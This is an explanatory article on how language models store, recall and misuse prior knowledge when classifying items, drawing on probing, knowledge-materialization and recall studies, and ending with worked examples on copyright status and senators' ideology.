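# Language models as knowledge bases for classification: what their prior knowledge adds and how it misleads

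## The idea of a language model as a knowledge base

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Training on a very large collection of writing adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or word fragment). Researchers and companies now use these models for classification, which means assigning each item in a set to one of several categories, for example sorting messages into "spam" and "not spam", news articles by topic, or politicians by party.

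A language model classifies an item using the item itself, the user's instructions and its prior knowledge. Prior knowledge is everything the model brings from training, including facts, word meanings and associations, whether true or false. Parametric knowledge is the part made up of facts stored in the weights rather than supplied in the prompt. Prior knowledge can lead a model to a label that isn't in the item, as when it gives a senator's party from the name alone. It can also lead to a label that the item contradicts. How far to trust either kind of label depends on what kind of knowledge base a language model is.

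### How a model classifies

To classify an item, the user writes a prompt containing the instructions, the category names and the item. Suppose the item is a film review and the prompt asks for one word, "positive" or "negative". The model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. If "positive" gets 0.60, "negative" gets 0.20 and the rest goes to other words, the label is "positive" at odds of 3 to 1. Many users instead let the model write an answer and match it against the list of categories, which is simpler but doesn't show how close the probabilities were.

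Zero-shot classification uses a prompt without any solved examples. Few-shot classification adds a few items with their correct labels to the prompt and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights by continuing the training on labelled items, often thousands of them. Users can also ask for step-by-step reasoning, in which the model writes intermediate text before it gives a label. The label then also depends on that text, including any facts in it, right or wrong.

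The simplest score for a classifier is accuracy, the share of items that get the correct label. Accuracy can be misleadingly high when one category is rare. If 50 of 1,000 messages contain threats, a program that labels every message "no threat" has an accuracy of 95%. The F1 score corrects for this by combining precision (the share of flagged messages that really are threats) with recall (the share of real threats that the classifier flags) as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A classifier that flags 60 messages and is right about 30 of them has a precision of 0.5, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of about 0.55, while the program that never flags anything has an F1 of zero.

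### Looking up and predicting

A knowledge base is a database of facts stored as triples of subject, predicate and object, such as (Barack Obama, wasBornIn, Hawaii). *Language Models as Knowledge Bases* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2020) defines a fact as a piece of knowledge about an entity that fits into such a triple or a short sentence. Wikidata, a volunteer-edited knowledge base and sister project of Wikipedia, holds about 1.6 billion triples, according to *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025).

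A Wikidata query for Alan Turing's birthplace returns an entry if there is one. A language model has no entries, so the user gives it the start of a sentence, "Alan Turing was born in", and takes the most likely continuation as the answer. In *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases*, Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) tried this with GPT-3, then one of the largest models. It gave London, the correct answer, a probability of 83%. For the citizenship of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, it gave France 67% and Canada 26%, but he is a citizen of France and the United States. For "Alan Turing married", it gave "Sara Lavington" 21%. Turing never married, and Wikidata explicitly records that he had no spouse.

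A model is also harder to correct than a database. GPT-3 gave Turing's place of death as Warrington instead of Wilmslow, and Razniewski and colleagues could only guess that the error came from reports about a memorial plaque at Warrington Crescent in London. A database editor would open the entry, check the reference and fix the error. But with a model, nobody has to decide in advance which relations are worth recording. GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's colleagues, a relation that the major knowledge bases leave out.

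Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they still cannot list their own contents on request. Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether its knowledge included more men or more women, and the answer was men. They counted the people in a large sample of facts generated by OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and found 1.16 women for every man.

For classification, the most important difference between a knowledge base and a language model is that a knowledge base can return no answer. A model that has to choose between two category names will choose one, and a user can't tell from the label alone whether the model firmly remembered the relevant fact or guessed.

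### The fill-in-the-blank test

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) named the idea and ran its first broad test. They took facts from existing collections and wrote one sentence template for each relation, with a blank for the object, as in "Dante was born in ____". A model passed if it ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates, the words shared by all the tested models' vocabularies. Answers therefore had to be a single token, which ruled out names such as "United Kingdom". The main collection, T-REx, supplied some 34,000 Wikidata facts across 41 relations.

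The best of the six models was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million weights that had learned to fill in blanks in Wikipedia and a collection of books. Petroni and colleagues compared it with a knowledge base built from text by a relation extractor, a program that turns sentences into triples. They gave the extractor the Wikipedia sentences that state the test facts, and an "oracle" that credited it with a right answer even when it had attached the fact to the wrong subject. On T-REx, the extractor scored 33.8% with the oracle and 6.1% without it, while BERT-large scored 32.3%. On a smaller collection of birthplaces, birth dates and places of death, BERT-large scored 10.5% and the extractor 7.6%.

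This was a striking result for a model that nobody had trained to store facts. It was still a poor database, since two answers in three were wrong. Accuracy also varied widely between types of relation. BERT-large got 74.5% on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, as with countries and capitals, but only 24.3% where both can have several. In the same comparison, a rule that ignores the subject and always gives the most common answer for the relation scored 22.0%.

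Petroni and colleagues warned that BERT might have learned which words tend to occur together without "understanding" the sentences. In one of their examples, BERT-large ranked Rome and Florence equally as the most likely birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, who came from Florence, followed by Naples, Milan and Bologna. This fits their concern, because someone who recognized only that the name was Italian could have produced the same list.

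### Knowledge or educated guess

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested this concern in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*. They built a second test with the same 41 relations, in which every possible answer to a relation occurs equally often. For an average relation, the five most common answers cover 48% of the cases in the original test and 8% in the new one. A model that retrieves facts should therefore spread its answers more evenly on the new test, but BERT-large hardly did. The five answers it gave most often made up 58% of its predictions on the original test and 52% on the new one, and its precision fell from 30.4% to 16.5%.

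They then hid the subject as well, so that the model saw only "____ was born in ____". For more than half of the relations, the answers it gave without a subject correlated with its answers to the full sentences at above 0.6. Much of the model's output therefore depended on the wording of the prompt rather than on the subject. This also explains why some odd prompts did well. When the task was to find where people worked, the template "x was born in y" scored 40%, while "x used to work in y" scored 11%. The birth template scored higher because the words it favours happen to match the answers in the test.

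Solved examples helped for a related reason. Ten of them raised precision from 30.4% to 36.2%, mostly by showing the model what type of answer the question called for, such as a city or a religion. Among candidates of the right type, the correct one moved up in the model's ranking about as often as it moved down. In classification, the list of categories already tells the model what type of answer to give, so it only has to choose between candidates of the same type, and the examples did little to improve that choice.

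Cao and colleagues conclude that such models cannot serve as reliable knowledge bases at all. Their objection is strong, but the figures support a milder conclusion. On the evened-out test, always giving the single best answer would score only 1.7%, and BERT-large scored almost ten times that. Some of the gap may come from clues in the names, as with Conti, but it is hard to attribute all of it to the wording of the prompt. Cao and colleagues also tested only BERT and a closely related model, and left GPT-type models for later work.

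### Writing the knowledge out

Even a network that is tiny by present standards can store many facts. Heinzerling and Inui trained one with 125 million weights to memorise a million Wikidata triples with 95% accuracy. It was still unclear how much a model learns from ordinary text, and a test of selected facts can only measure the knowledge its designers thought to ask about.

*Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduces GPTKB, a method in which the model's output determines which facts are collected. It starts with a single entity, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and prompts the model for triples about him. The model then identifies the named entities among the objects in those triples, such as the university MIT, and each becomes the subject of a new query. The first run went ten levels deep, after which the researchers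 merged duplicate relations and classes and some duplicate entities. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeats the process with a stronger model, and *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) rebuilds the method for version 2.0.

| Version | Main model | Triples | Entities | Cost | Running time | Judged true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
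| GPTKB (2024) | GPT-4o-mini | 101 million | 2.9 million | $3,500 | 27 hours | 31% |
| v1.5 (2025) | GPT-4.1 | 100 million | 6.1 million | $14,136 | 18 days | 75.5% |
| 2.0 (2026) | GPT-5.1 | 38.4 million | 1.6 million | $6,992 | 70 days | 92.8% |

The last column comes from automatic checks of about 1,000 random triples against web search results. For the first version, the checker rated another 61% of triples as plausible but unconfirmed and 7% as false. People also checked 200 triples from version 2.0 and found 94.5% true.

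The rise comes partly from better models and partly from how entities are identified. Earlier versions used names alone, so they treated Munich the city and *Munich* the 2005 film as one entity. Version 2.0 gives each entity a number and a short description. With names alone, the same material would list 365 members of the eurozone; version 2.0 lists 30, and the true number is 21. The descriptions also help the checker. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the share of triples judged true drops from 92.8% to 80.0% when the checker does not see the descriptions. That is not far above version 1.5's 75.5%, so much of the latest gain may come from making clear what each triple is about.

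Even so, a model that only guessed from the wording of a prompt could hardly produce tens of millions of triples and have nine in ten hold up when checked, even if that count includes easy ones. On this evidence, the 2021 objection does not apply to current models in general.

However, the same 92.8% accuracy should not be expected from a classifier that relies on memory. GPTKB measures statements that the model itself supplied, whereas a user who wants 5,000 local charities sorted by purpose supplies the list, and the model may have little information about most of them. Coverage is also uneven. Ghosh and colleagues found that 31.5% of the nationalities in version 1.5 were American and only about 1% were Chinese.

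The model also doesn't produce the same facts each time. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, ran small versions of the procedure ten times for each of three topics with GPT-4.1-mini. The runs were similar in size, but two runs on the same topic shared only a third to a half of their entities by exact name. Looser matching raised the overlap to 58–69%, and well-known entities recurred more reliably than obscure ones. A model may also fail to recall a stored fact when asked about it from a different direction.

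### Three sources of a label

A label can thus draw on the input, the instructions and prior knowledge. The input and prior knowledge supply content, and the instructions determine which of the two should count. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) illustrates both sources of content. A model can name the official language of Austria from prior knowledge, but it can also follow a prompt that tells it to pretend the language is Tagalog. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a reader who asks a model about an opinion article. The model should use the article to answer "What is the main argument?", but it needs outside knowledge to answer "What are some criticisms of this argument?" because the article may mislead.

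A rule from probability theory shows how input and prior knowledge combine. For two labels A and B:

**posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio**

The prior odds are how many times more probable A is than B before reading the text. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the text would be if A were true than if B were true. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, which are how many times more probable A is than B after reading the text. A language model does not carry out this multiplication as a separate step, and its probabilities need not match real frequencies, but the rule can still help explain why a label is wrong.

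In an invented example, a model must decide from a short statement by a hauliers' association whether the association opposes or supports a new road toll. From its training, the model starts with odds of 4 to 1 for "opposes". The statement is guarded but praises the toll's effect on traffic, and a supporter would be twice as likely as an opponent to write it. The likelihood ratio for "opposes" is therefore 1/2, which reduces the odds to 2 to 1 (4 × 1/2 = 2). The model answers "opposes" with a probability of about 67%. From the text alone, it would have answered "supports" with the same probability. The label would change only if a supporter were more than four times as likely as an opponent to write the statement.

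Whether "opposes" is a mistake depends on the question. If the user wants to know where the association most probably stands, using the prior improves the answer, provided that the 4 to 1 odds are about right and still up to date, because one guarded statement is weak evidence against a long record. If the user wants to know what position the statement expresses, the record is irrelevant, the prior odds should be 1 to 1, and "opposes" is an error. This error does not average out over many texts, because the model shifts its reading of every hesitant statement towards the organisation's old position. A researcher looking for organisations that have changed their minds would therefore find too few of them.

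Prior knowledge still matters when the prior odds are set to 1 to 1, because it also shapes the likelihood ratio. The model needs it to recognize that praise for the effect on traffic is more likely to come from a supporter. Judging only the text means ignoring knowledge of the association while still using knowledge of the language.

How much a model relies on its prior knowledge also varies from item to item. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, compare two prompts. One states that Harry hugged Voldemort and asks how friendly Harry Potter and Lord Voldemort are. The other does the same for Susie and Alia, two names without a history. They expected a model to rely on memory in the first case and on the sentence in the second. To test this more generally, they measured how far added sentences shift a model's answers about an entity,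 using 122 relations and a mix of real and made-up entities. In the model they examined most closely, the answers shifted less for entities that were common in its training data. A classifier may therefore follow the text for an unknown association and its memory for a famous one, even with the same dataset and prompt. Some models also favour one category name before seeing any item, but this label prior has a different origin.

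An instruction can partly control whether a model answers from the text or from its prior knowledge. Minder and colleagues gave models a false statement, "Paris is in England", asked where Paris is, and added an instruction either to follow the statement or to ignore it. A model passed only if it answered "England" under the first instruction and "France" under the second. After fine-tuning on such cases, versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma passed 85% to 95% of the time. When the researchers studied Llama 3.1 more closely, fine-tuning and solved examples both worked better than the instruction alone. Telling a model to judge only the text may therefore not stop its prior knowledge from influencing the answer.

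## How a stored fact is recalled and turned into a label

Sometimes the item doesn't contain the answer, and the user wants the model to supply it from memory. For example, the model might be given only the name of a band, Love and Money, and asked whether the band formed before 1990. The band formed in 1985. To choose the right label other than by luck, the model must have stored that year during training, and it must then retrieve the year in response to the question and compare it with 1990. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same wrong label, but the remedies differ. More training text can supply a missing fact, while a different prompt may be enough if the model stored the fact but failed to retrieve it.

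### Stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated storage from retrieval. They tested 13 models from Google and OpenAI on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

To test whether a model had encoded this fact, they gave it the opening of the Wikipedia article, cut off just before Paterson's name, and let it continue. A second version kept most of the same text but ended by asking who the bassist was. To test whether the model could also recall the fact, they removed the article and asked four short questions. Two were direct questions asking for the bassist, and two were reversed, asking which band Paterson had formed with the three musicians. Each pair had one question worded like the article and one in everyday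 language.

Every model answered each question eight times. If g(q) is the share of correct answers to question q, leaving out answers too vague to grade, the definitions are:

**encoded: g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two questions with the article**

**recalled: g(q) > 0.5 for all four questions without it**

The encoding test did not allow written reasoning, because a model could use it to work out an answer it had not stored. The recall test was run both with and without written reasoning.

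| Model | Encoded | Recalled without reasoning | Recalled with or without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini 3 and GPT-5 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. Larger size mostly helped models store facts. Between the smallest and the largest Gemma model, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but impossible for the model to recall even with reasoning rose from 13% to 32%.

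The recall test is strict, since a model that fails any one of the four questions counts as not recalling the fact. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had encoded, so a user who asks a single ordinary question will see fewer failures than the table suggests. The encoding figures apply only to facts from the first paragraphs of Wikipedia articles.

Obscure facts were harder to recall even when the model had stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of the pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, but it recalled 63.3% of the stored obscure facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. A classifier may therefore do well on the famous names a user tries first and much worse on obscure ones.

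Reversed questions were harder too. GPT-5 passed both reversed questions for 74% of encoded facts, and both direct questions for 82.9%. But the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce. When the researchers turned the questions into multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on the reversed questions, and the other four did about equally well on both kinds.

The test result is encouraging for classification, which is also a kind of multiple choice, but only for some categories. The options in the test included the right answer, Love and Money, alongside Friends Again, Set the Tone and Deacon Blue. Sorting politicians by party offers the same kind of choice because the party names are the answers. But the label "formed before 1990" doesn't contain the year 1985, so the model still has to retrieve it.

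Calderon and colleagues ran 104 comparisons between article-like and everyday wordings of the question and found no significant effect. Cao and colleagues had found BERT highly sensitive to the template, so newer models seem to handle rewording better, at least when the question is clear and complete.

### Why a memorised sentence may not answer a question

Nobody outside Google and OpenAI knows exactly what Gemini and GPT-5 were trained on, so it is hard to explain why these models recall one fact and not another. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They generated biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small models only on these biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and then asked the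 same questions about the other half.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) report in part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* that a model trained on one biography of each person could reproduce the text but answered questions about it with an average accuracy of only 9.7%. Average accuracy rose to 96.6% when each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order. Neither more fine-tuning nor a larger model made up for the lack of variety.

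Probes help explain why. A probe is a simple classifier that tries to read a fact from the model's internal activity at a given word. When the model had trained on varied versions of Anya's biography, a probe could read her employer from the activity at her name. When it had trained on only one fixed version, the information was spread over the other words of the biography. A question contains her name but not those other words, so a model trained on the fixed version lacks the cues it needs to recall her employer.

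This may also explain the results for obscure facts in real models. A popular subject appears on many web pages in many wordings, while an obscure one may appear only in one article and its copies. Calderon and colleagues measured page views rather than the number of wordings, so they couldn't test this directly. Allen-Zhu and Li also found that varied biographies of some people improved recall for others who had only one biography. Obscure subjects may therefore benefit from what a model learns about famous ones.

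The biographies always gave the name before the other details. When Allen-Zhu and Li reversed the question, supplying the details and asking for the name, accuracy was close to zero, even with varied texts and larger models. It rose only when they rewrote the training texts so that some details came before the name. GPT-4 had similar trouble. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time. GPT-5 did far better, scoring 74% on reversed Wikipedia facts, perhaps because the web states many facts in both orders.

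For a user with a list of 5,000 companies, asking for each company's headquarters in turn is safer than asking which companies are headquartered in Ohio. The second question reverses the usual order and relies on the weaker form of recall.

### How reasoning helps recall

Reasoning in writing helps models recall many of the facts they miss when asked directly. In the tests by Calderon and colleagues, models trained to reason recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but not recalled directly, and fewer than 20% of those they had not encoded. The gains were largest where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20 points on obscure facts and 11 on popular ones, and GPT-5's gap between direct and reversed questions shrank from 9 points to 2.

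It is surprising at first that reasoning helps models answer questions like "Who was the bassist?", which have no steps to work through. To find out why, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, tested models with reasoning switched on and off. They used two sets of 1,000 factual questions: SimpleQA-Verified, which is difficult, and EntityQuestions, which follows fixed templates. Reasoning helped on both. It helped no more on questions that required several steps than on simple ones, which suggests that most of the benefit came from better recall.

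Reasoning before answering may help a model recall facts by giving it extra computation. A model does a limited amount of computation per token, so writing more text before the answer allows more computation, whatever its content. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think", repeated to the same length. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single "Let me think" helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

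The other explanation is priming, in which a related fact makes the wanted one easier to retrieve. Asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but when allowed to reason it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then switched reasoning off and supplied the facts from that list, except the statement that gave the answer, and the model again named Birendra. When they supplied meaningless text of similar length instead, it named the seventh king.

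The researchers repeated this procedure on both sets of questions, and real facts clearly beat meaningless text. They conclude that priming accounts for most of the benefit of reasoning. However, their main measure is whether at least one of up to 100 attempts is right, and a classifier usually gets only one. In a later comparison in the same study, ordinary reasoning gave single-attempt accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9%, only slightly above the 26.2% and 55.4% with filler. If these figures are comparable, extra computation alone may explain much of the gain from reasoning when only one attempt is allowed.

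Reasoning can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts in each piece of reasoning. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of answers were right when every intermediate fact was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Part of this difference exists because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. The researchers therefore compared different attempts at the same question, plotting the share of right answers after false facts against the share after correct ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. Answers were still less often right after false facts, but the effect looks smaller than in the raw figures. Random variation between attempts can also pull such a slope below 1.

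Checking the intermediate facts was still useful. Keeping only the attempts in which the model stated facts and all of them were correct would have raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on the harder set and from 56.9% to 59.8% on the other. The gain is modest for a procedure that needs several attempts per question and a web search for every fact.

Developers can also train a model to recall better. Most reasoning models are trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming, where a program rewards correct answers. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, applied the same method to trivia questions, using OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Before this training, the model correctly answered 45.2% of TriviaQA questions without reasoning and 60.1% with reasoning. The training raised accuracy with reasoning to 70.0%. On StrategyQA, a set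 of yes-or-no questions such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.5%.

Training barely raised the score on SimpleQA, a collection of difficult factual questions, from 3.5% to 4.1%. A model with 20 billion weights may not have stored most of those facts, in which case better recall can't help. The reasoning did not look much better after training either. Often the trained model just stated the right answer sooner. Without any training, adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised trivia scores by about one point. Even GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 90.8% to 91.5% on TriviaQA.

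### From a fact to a category

A model that has recalled a fact still has to apply it. Allen-Zhu and Li isolated this step using models that could state the birth date of everyone in the invented biographies with near-perfect accuracy. They fine-tuned these models to say whether a person was born in an even month, then tested them on people who were not in the fine-tuning questions. In one condition the model answered immediately, and in the other it wrote down the month (e.g. "October") before answering.

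They also gave each of 100 majors an arbitrary "luckiness" score and asked the models to sort people into five groups by their major's score. This resembles an invented coding scheme, because nothing in the biographies links a major to its group. In other questions, the models had to compare two people. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning on 10,000 and on 50,000 people. The baseline is the accuracy a model could reach without knowing anything about the person.

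| Task | Baseline | 10,000: at once | 10,000: fact first | 50,000: at once | 50,000: fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in an even month? | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Born in a later month than another person? | 54.2% | 65.4% | 87.7% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which of five groups does the major belong to? | 20.0% | 23.6% | 86.4% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Is the major luckier than another person's? | 50.5% | 52.5% | 88.8% | 53.9% | 99.6% |

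The model needed 50,000 examples to learn to sort the twelve months into odd and even with 95% accuracy when it answered without first stating the month. The task should take a few dozen. It learned almost nothing about classifying majors this way, although it could name 98% of them when asked. Practice at stating the fact first did not improve its answers when it skipped that step, and neither did extra training in recalling the facts.

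When the model does state the fact, its accuracy is easy to estimate. If it states the right fact with probability r, and otherwise gets the label right by chance with probability c, then:

**label accuracy ≈ r + (1 − r) × c**

In the even-month test with 10,000 people, the model wrote the correct month 91.0% of the time. The formula gives an accuracy of 0.910 + 0.090 × 0.5 = 95.5%, close to the observed 94.2%. Nearly all the remaining error therefore came from recalling the month rather than from classifying it once it was written.

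Before fine-tuning, these tiny models had been trained only on biographies, which did not include the idea of an even month. A commercial model's training data does include it, but GPT-4 showed a similar weakness in 2023. It could state the birth dates of the celebrities in Allen-Zhu and Li's test 99% of the time. When asked directly which of two celebrities was born first, it was right 71.1% of the time for those born between 1900 and 1950 and 52.3% for those born between 1900 and 1910. Guessing would be right about 50% of the time. In the examples Allen-Zhu and Li published, GPT-4 answered correctly once it had written out the dates.

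### What newer models can do without writing

More recent models can combine some recalled facts without writing out the intermediate steps. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The models had to answer immediately, without first writing down the age. Always giving the most likely answer would score below 5%. GPT-4 got 9.7% of these two-step questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell to 34% on three-step questions, and every model scored at or near chance on four-step questions.

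Gemini's figures come from prompts with filler after the question (the numbers from 1 to 300), which improved its accuracy. Without the filler, Gemini answered 46% of the two-step questions correctly. Its figures are also less certain than Claude's because Gemini 3 Pro has no setting to turn reasoning off. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted every answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have remained.

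Models were better at adding two facts together than at using one fact to find the next. Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% of these sums right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7%. A model asked directly may therefore be able to assign a label that depends on two independent facts, but it is less dependable when the label requires a chain of facts.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found the same weakness under controlled conditions, after fine-tuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models couldn't combine two invented facts without writing out the steps, but they sometimes could when one of the two was a real fact learned in their original training. Tests that use only invented facts may therefore underestimate how well models combine familiar ones. But a company's own data, taught to a model by fine-tuning, may behave more like the invented facts.

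When a model has to combine two facts, the second step is often the one that fails. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained a model on a synthetic corpus and found that its accuracy on two-step questions rose and then declined during training. The decline came from the second step, while the model could still recall both facts. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes similar findings from earlier studies of models' internals, in which models retrieved the intermediate fact correctly but their later layers often didn't use it.

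Putting the facts in the prompt helps only if the model is capable enough to use them. Part 4.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question that required combining the two kinds of statement. Most models with up to 8 billion weights, trained on up to a trillion tokens, did no better than guessing. The best reached about 50%, where chance was 33.3%. But when Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 tables of every fact it might need, and repeated the tables, it answered all two-step and three-step questions correctly. For a strong model, the larger obstacle is therefore recalling the facts, which it no longer has to do when the prompt states them.

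### Shortcuts when comparing things

A model that doesn't use the relevant fact still answers, relying on other cues. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025) identified some of these cues in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* by asking ten open models, with 1 billion to 32 billion weights, which of two things had the higher value on some attribute. The ten attributes were the atomic numbers of elements, building heights, city populations, country populations, mountain elevations, the hotness of peppers, people's follower counts, river lengths, stadium capacities and university enrolments.

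The researchers also asked each model for the numbers themselves, such as the lengths of the Danube and the Nile, and compared the model's direct choice with the choice its numbers implied. For every model, the numbers ranked the pairs more accurately than the direct answers did, so the models often had good enough information and did not use it.

Finding out what the models used instead takes care, because the cues usually favor the correct answer. Mount Everest is famous because it is the highest mountain, so a model that always picks the more famous mountain will often be right. Lehmann and colleagues therefore recorded four yes-or-no properties of each comparison: whether the larger item came first in the question, whether it was the more popular one, whether its name was more closely associated with words such as "longest", and whether the model's own numbers ranked the pair correctly.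 They drew the same number of comparisons for each of the 16 possible combinations, so that no cue was correlated with another or right more than half the time.

They then calculated a risk ratio for each property:

**risk ratio = accuracy when the property holds ÷ accuracy when it does not**

If a model is right 80% of the time when the longer river comes first and 40% when it comes second, the risk ratio for order is 2. A ratio of 1 means the property has no effect on accuracy. For order, the researchers reported the size of the effect regardless of which position a model preferred.

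Order had the strongest effect of the three shortcuts in every model, with a ratio of almost 2 in the smallest Qwen3 model. The ratios were roughly 1.1 to 1.25 for popularity and about 1.05 to 1.15 for association with words such as "longest". Both effects are small but appeared in models of all sizes. The ratio for the model's own numbers grew with model size and reached about 1.5 in the largest models. In most small and medium models, the order of the names had a stronger effect than the model's own numbers.

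Larger models gave better answers, but the numbers they produced were not always more accurate. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B produced more accurate numbers than some models several times their size, yet made less accurate comparisons. To explain this, Lehmann and colleagues separated the cases in which a model's answers followed its numbers from those in which they followed the shortcuts. The answers of the 32-billion-weight models tended to follow their numbers when the two values were far enough apart for even a rough estimate to give the right order. These models relied more on shortcuts when their numbers were inaccurate or changed with the wording of the prompt. For the smallest models, these conditions made almost no difference. The analysis is descriptive and doesn't establish why the models differ, but it is consistent with the gap between the accuracy of their numbers and the accuracy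 of their comparisons.

Written reasoning raised the accuracy of the three Qwen3 models by 5 to 9 points and made their answers more consistent, though not fully consistent, with their own numbers. In a sample of the reasoning, the researchers found many cases in which the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to support it. Some answers exceeded the 1,024-token limit. All ten models are small compared with current commercial ones, so the exact ratios may not apply to larger models. The test is easy to repeat, and swapping the order of the names requires only one more question.

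### Ask for the fact, check it, then ask for the label

When a label depends on a definite fact, these results support asking for the fact separately. For example, a library that wants to digitise old novels might need to sort 2,000 novelists into "free" and "in copyright". In the European Union, a novel generally stays in copyright until 70 years after the end of the year in which its author died, so in 2026 the works of authors who died in 1955 or earlier are free to use.

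If a library asks a model directly whether a novel is still in copyright, the answer may be out of date. Thomas Mann died in August 1955, and his novels came out of copyright only in January 2026, so nearly everything a model has read about their copyright dates from when they were still protected. The year of his death doesn't change, and the library can look it up.

The first prompt should therefore ask only for the year of death, let the model reason, and allow the answer "unknown". It should not mention copyright. Lehmann and colleagues' examples suggest that a model may otherwise choose a label first and then give a year that fits it.

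The next step is to check the years. Suppose Wikidata gives the year of death for 1,500 of the novelists, so the library needs the model only for the other 500. Testing the model on the 1,500 would probably overstate its accuracy on the other 500, because novelists missing from Wikidata tend to be obscure and models recall obscure facts less well. The library instead looks up a random 50 of the 500 by hand and finds that the model gave the right year for 35, or 70%.

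If a wrong year is equally likely to fall on either side of the 1955 cutoff, the expected accuracy of the labels is 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 85%, or about 75 wrong labels among the 500. A small error in the year is most likely to change the label near 1955, so the library checks the authors whose stated year of death lies between 1945 and 1965. Suppose there are 120 such authors, and 50 of them have wrong labels. Correcting these leaves about 25 errors and raises accuracy to 95%. The library could not have known which authors to check first from the labels alone.

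The library needs a label only then, and a line of code can assign it by comparing each year with 1955. If applying the rule takes more judgement, the library can give the model the checked fact and the rule in a new prompt. The prompt should leave out the author's name unless the rule depends on it, because a famous name can influence the answer again.

This method takes more computation than asking a single question, and it requires a fact that someone can check. It can be used for a person's year of death, but not for a politician's position between left and right, because there is no single entry to look up.

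## Classifying politicians, agencies and news outlets from memory

Political scientists can't observe a politician's position between left and right directly, so they estimate it from votes, donations or surveys, and each method gives a somewhat different answer. A language model can also give a position when prompted with little more than a name, and its answers often agree closely with the established measures. It may be repeating a published rating, reflecting the person's general reputation, or inferring a position from many facts learned in training. These possibilities are hard to tell apart, but which one applies affects how far a user can trust the label.

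### Comparing senators in pairs

Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to compare the 102 senators who served in the US Congress of January 2019 to January 2021. A latent position is one that researchers must estimate because they cannot observe it directly. Each prompt gave two senators' names, parties and states and asked which was more liberal, "based on past voting records and statements". The model compared each of the 5,151 possible pairs three times.

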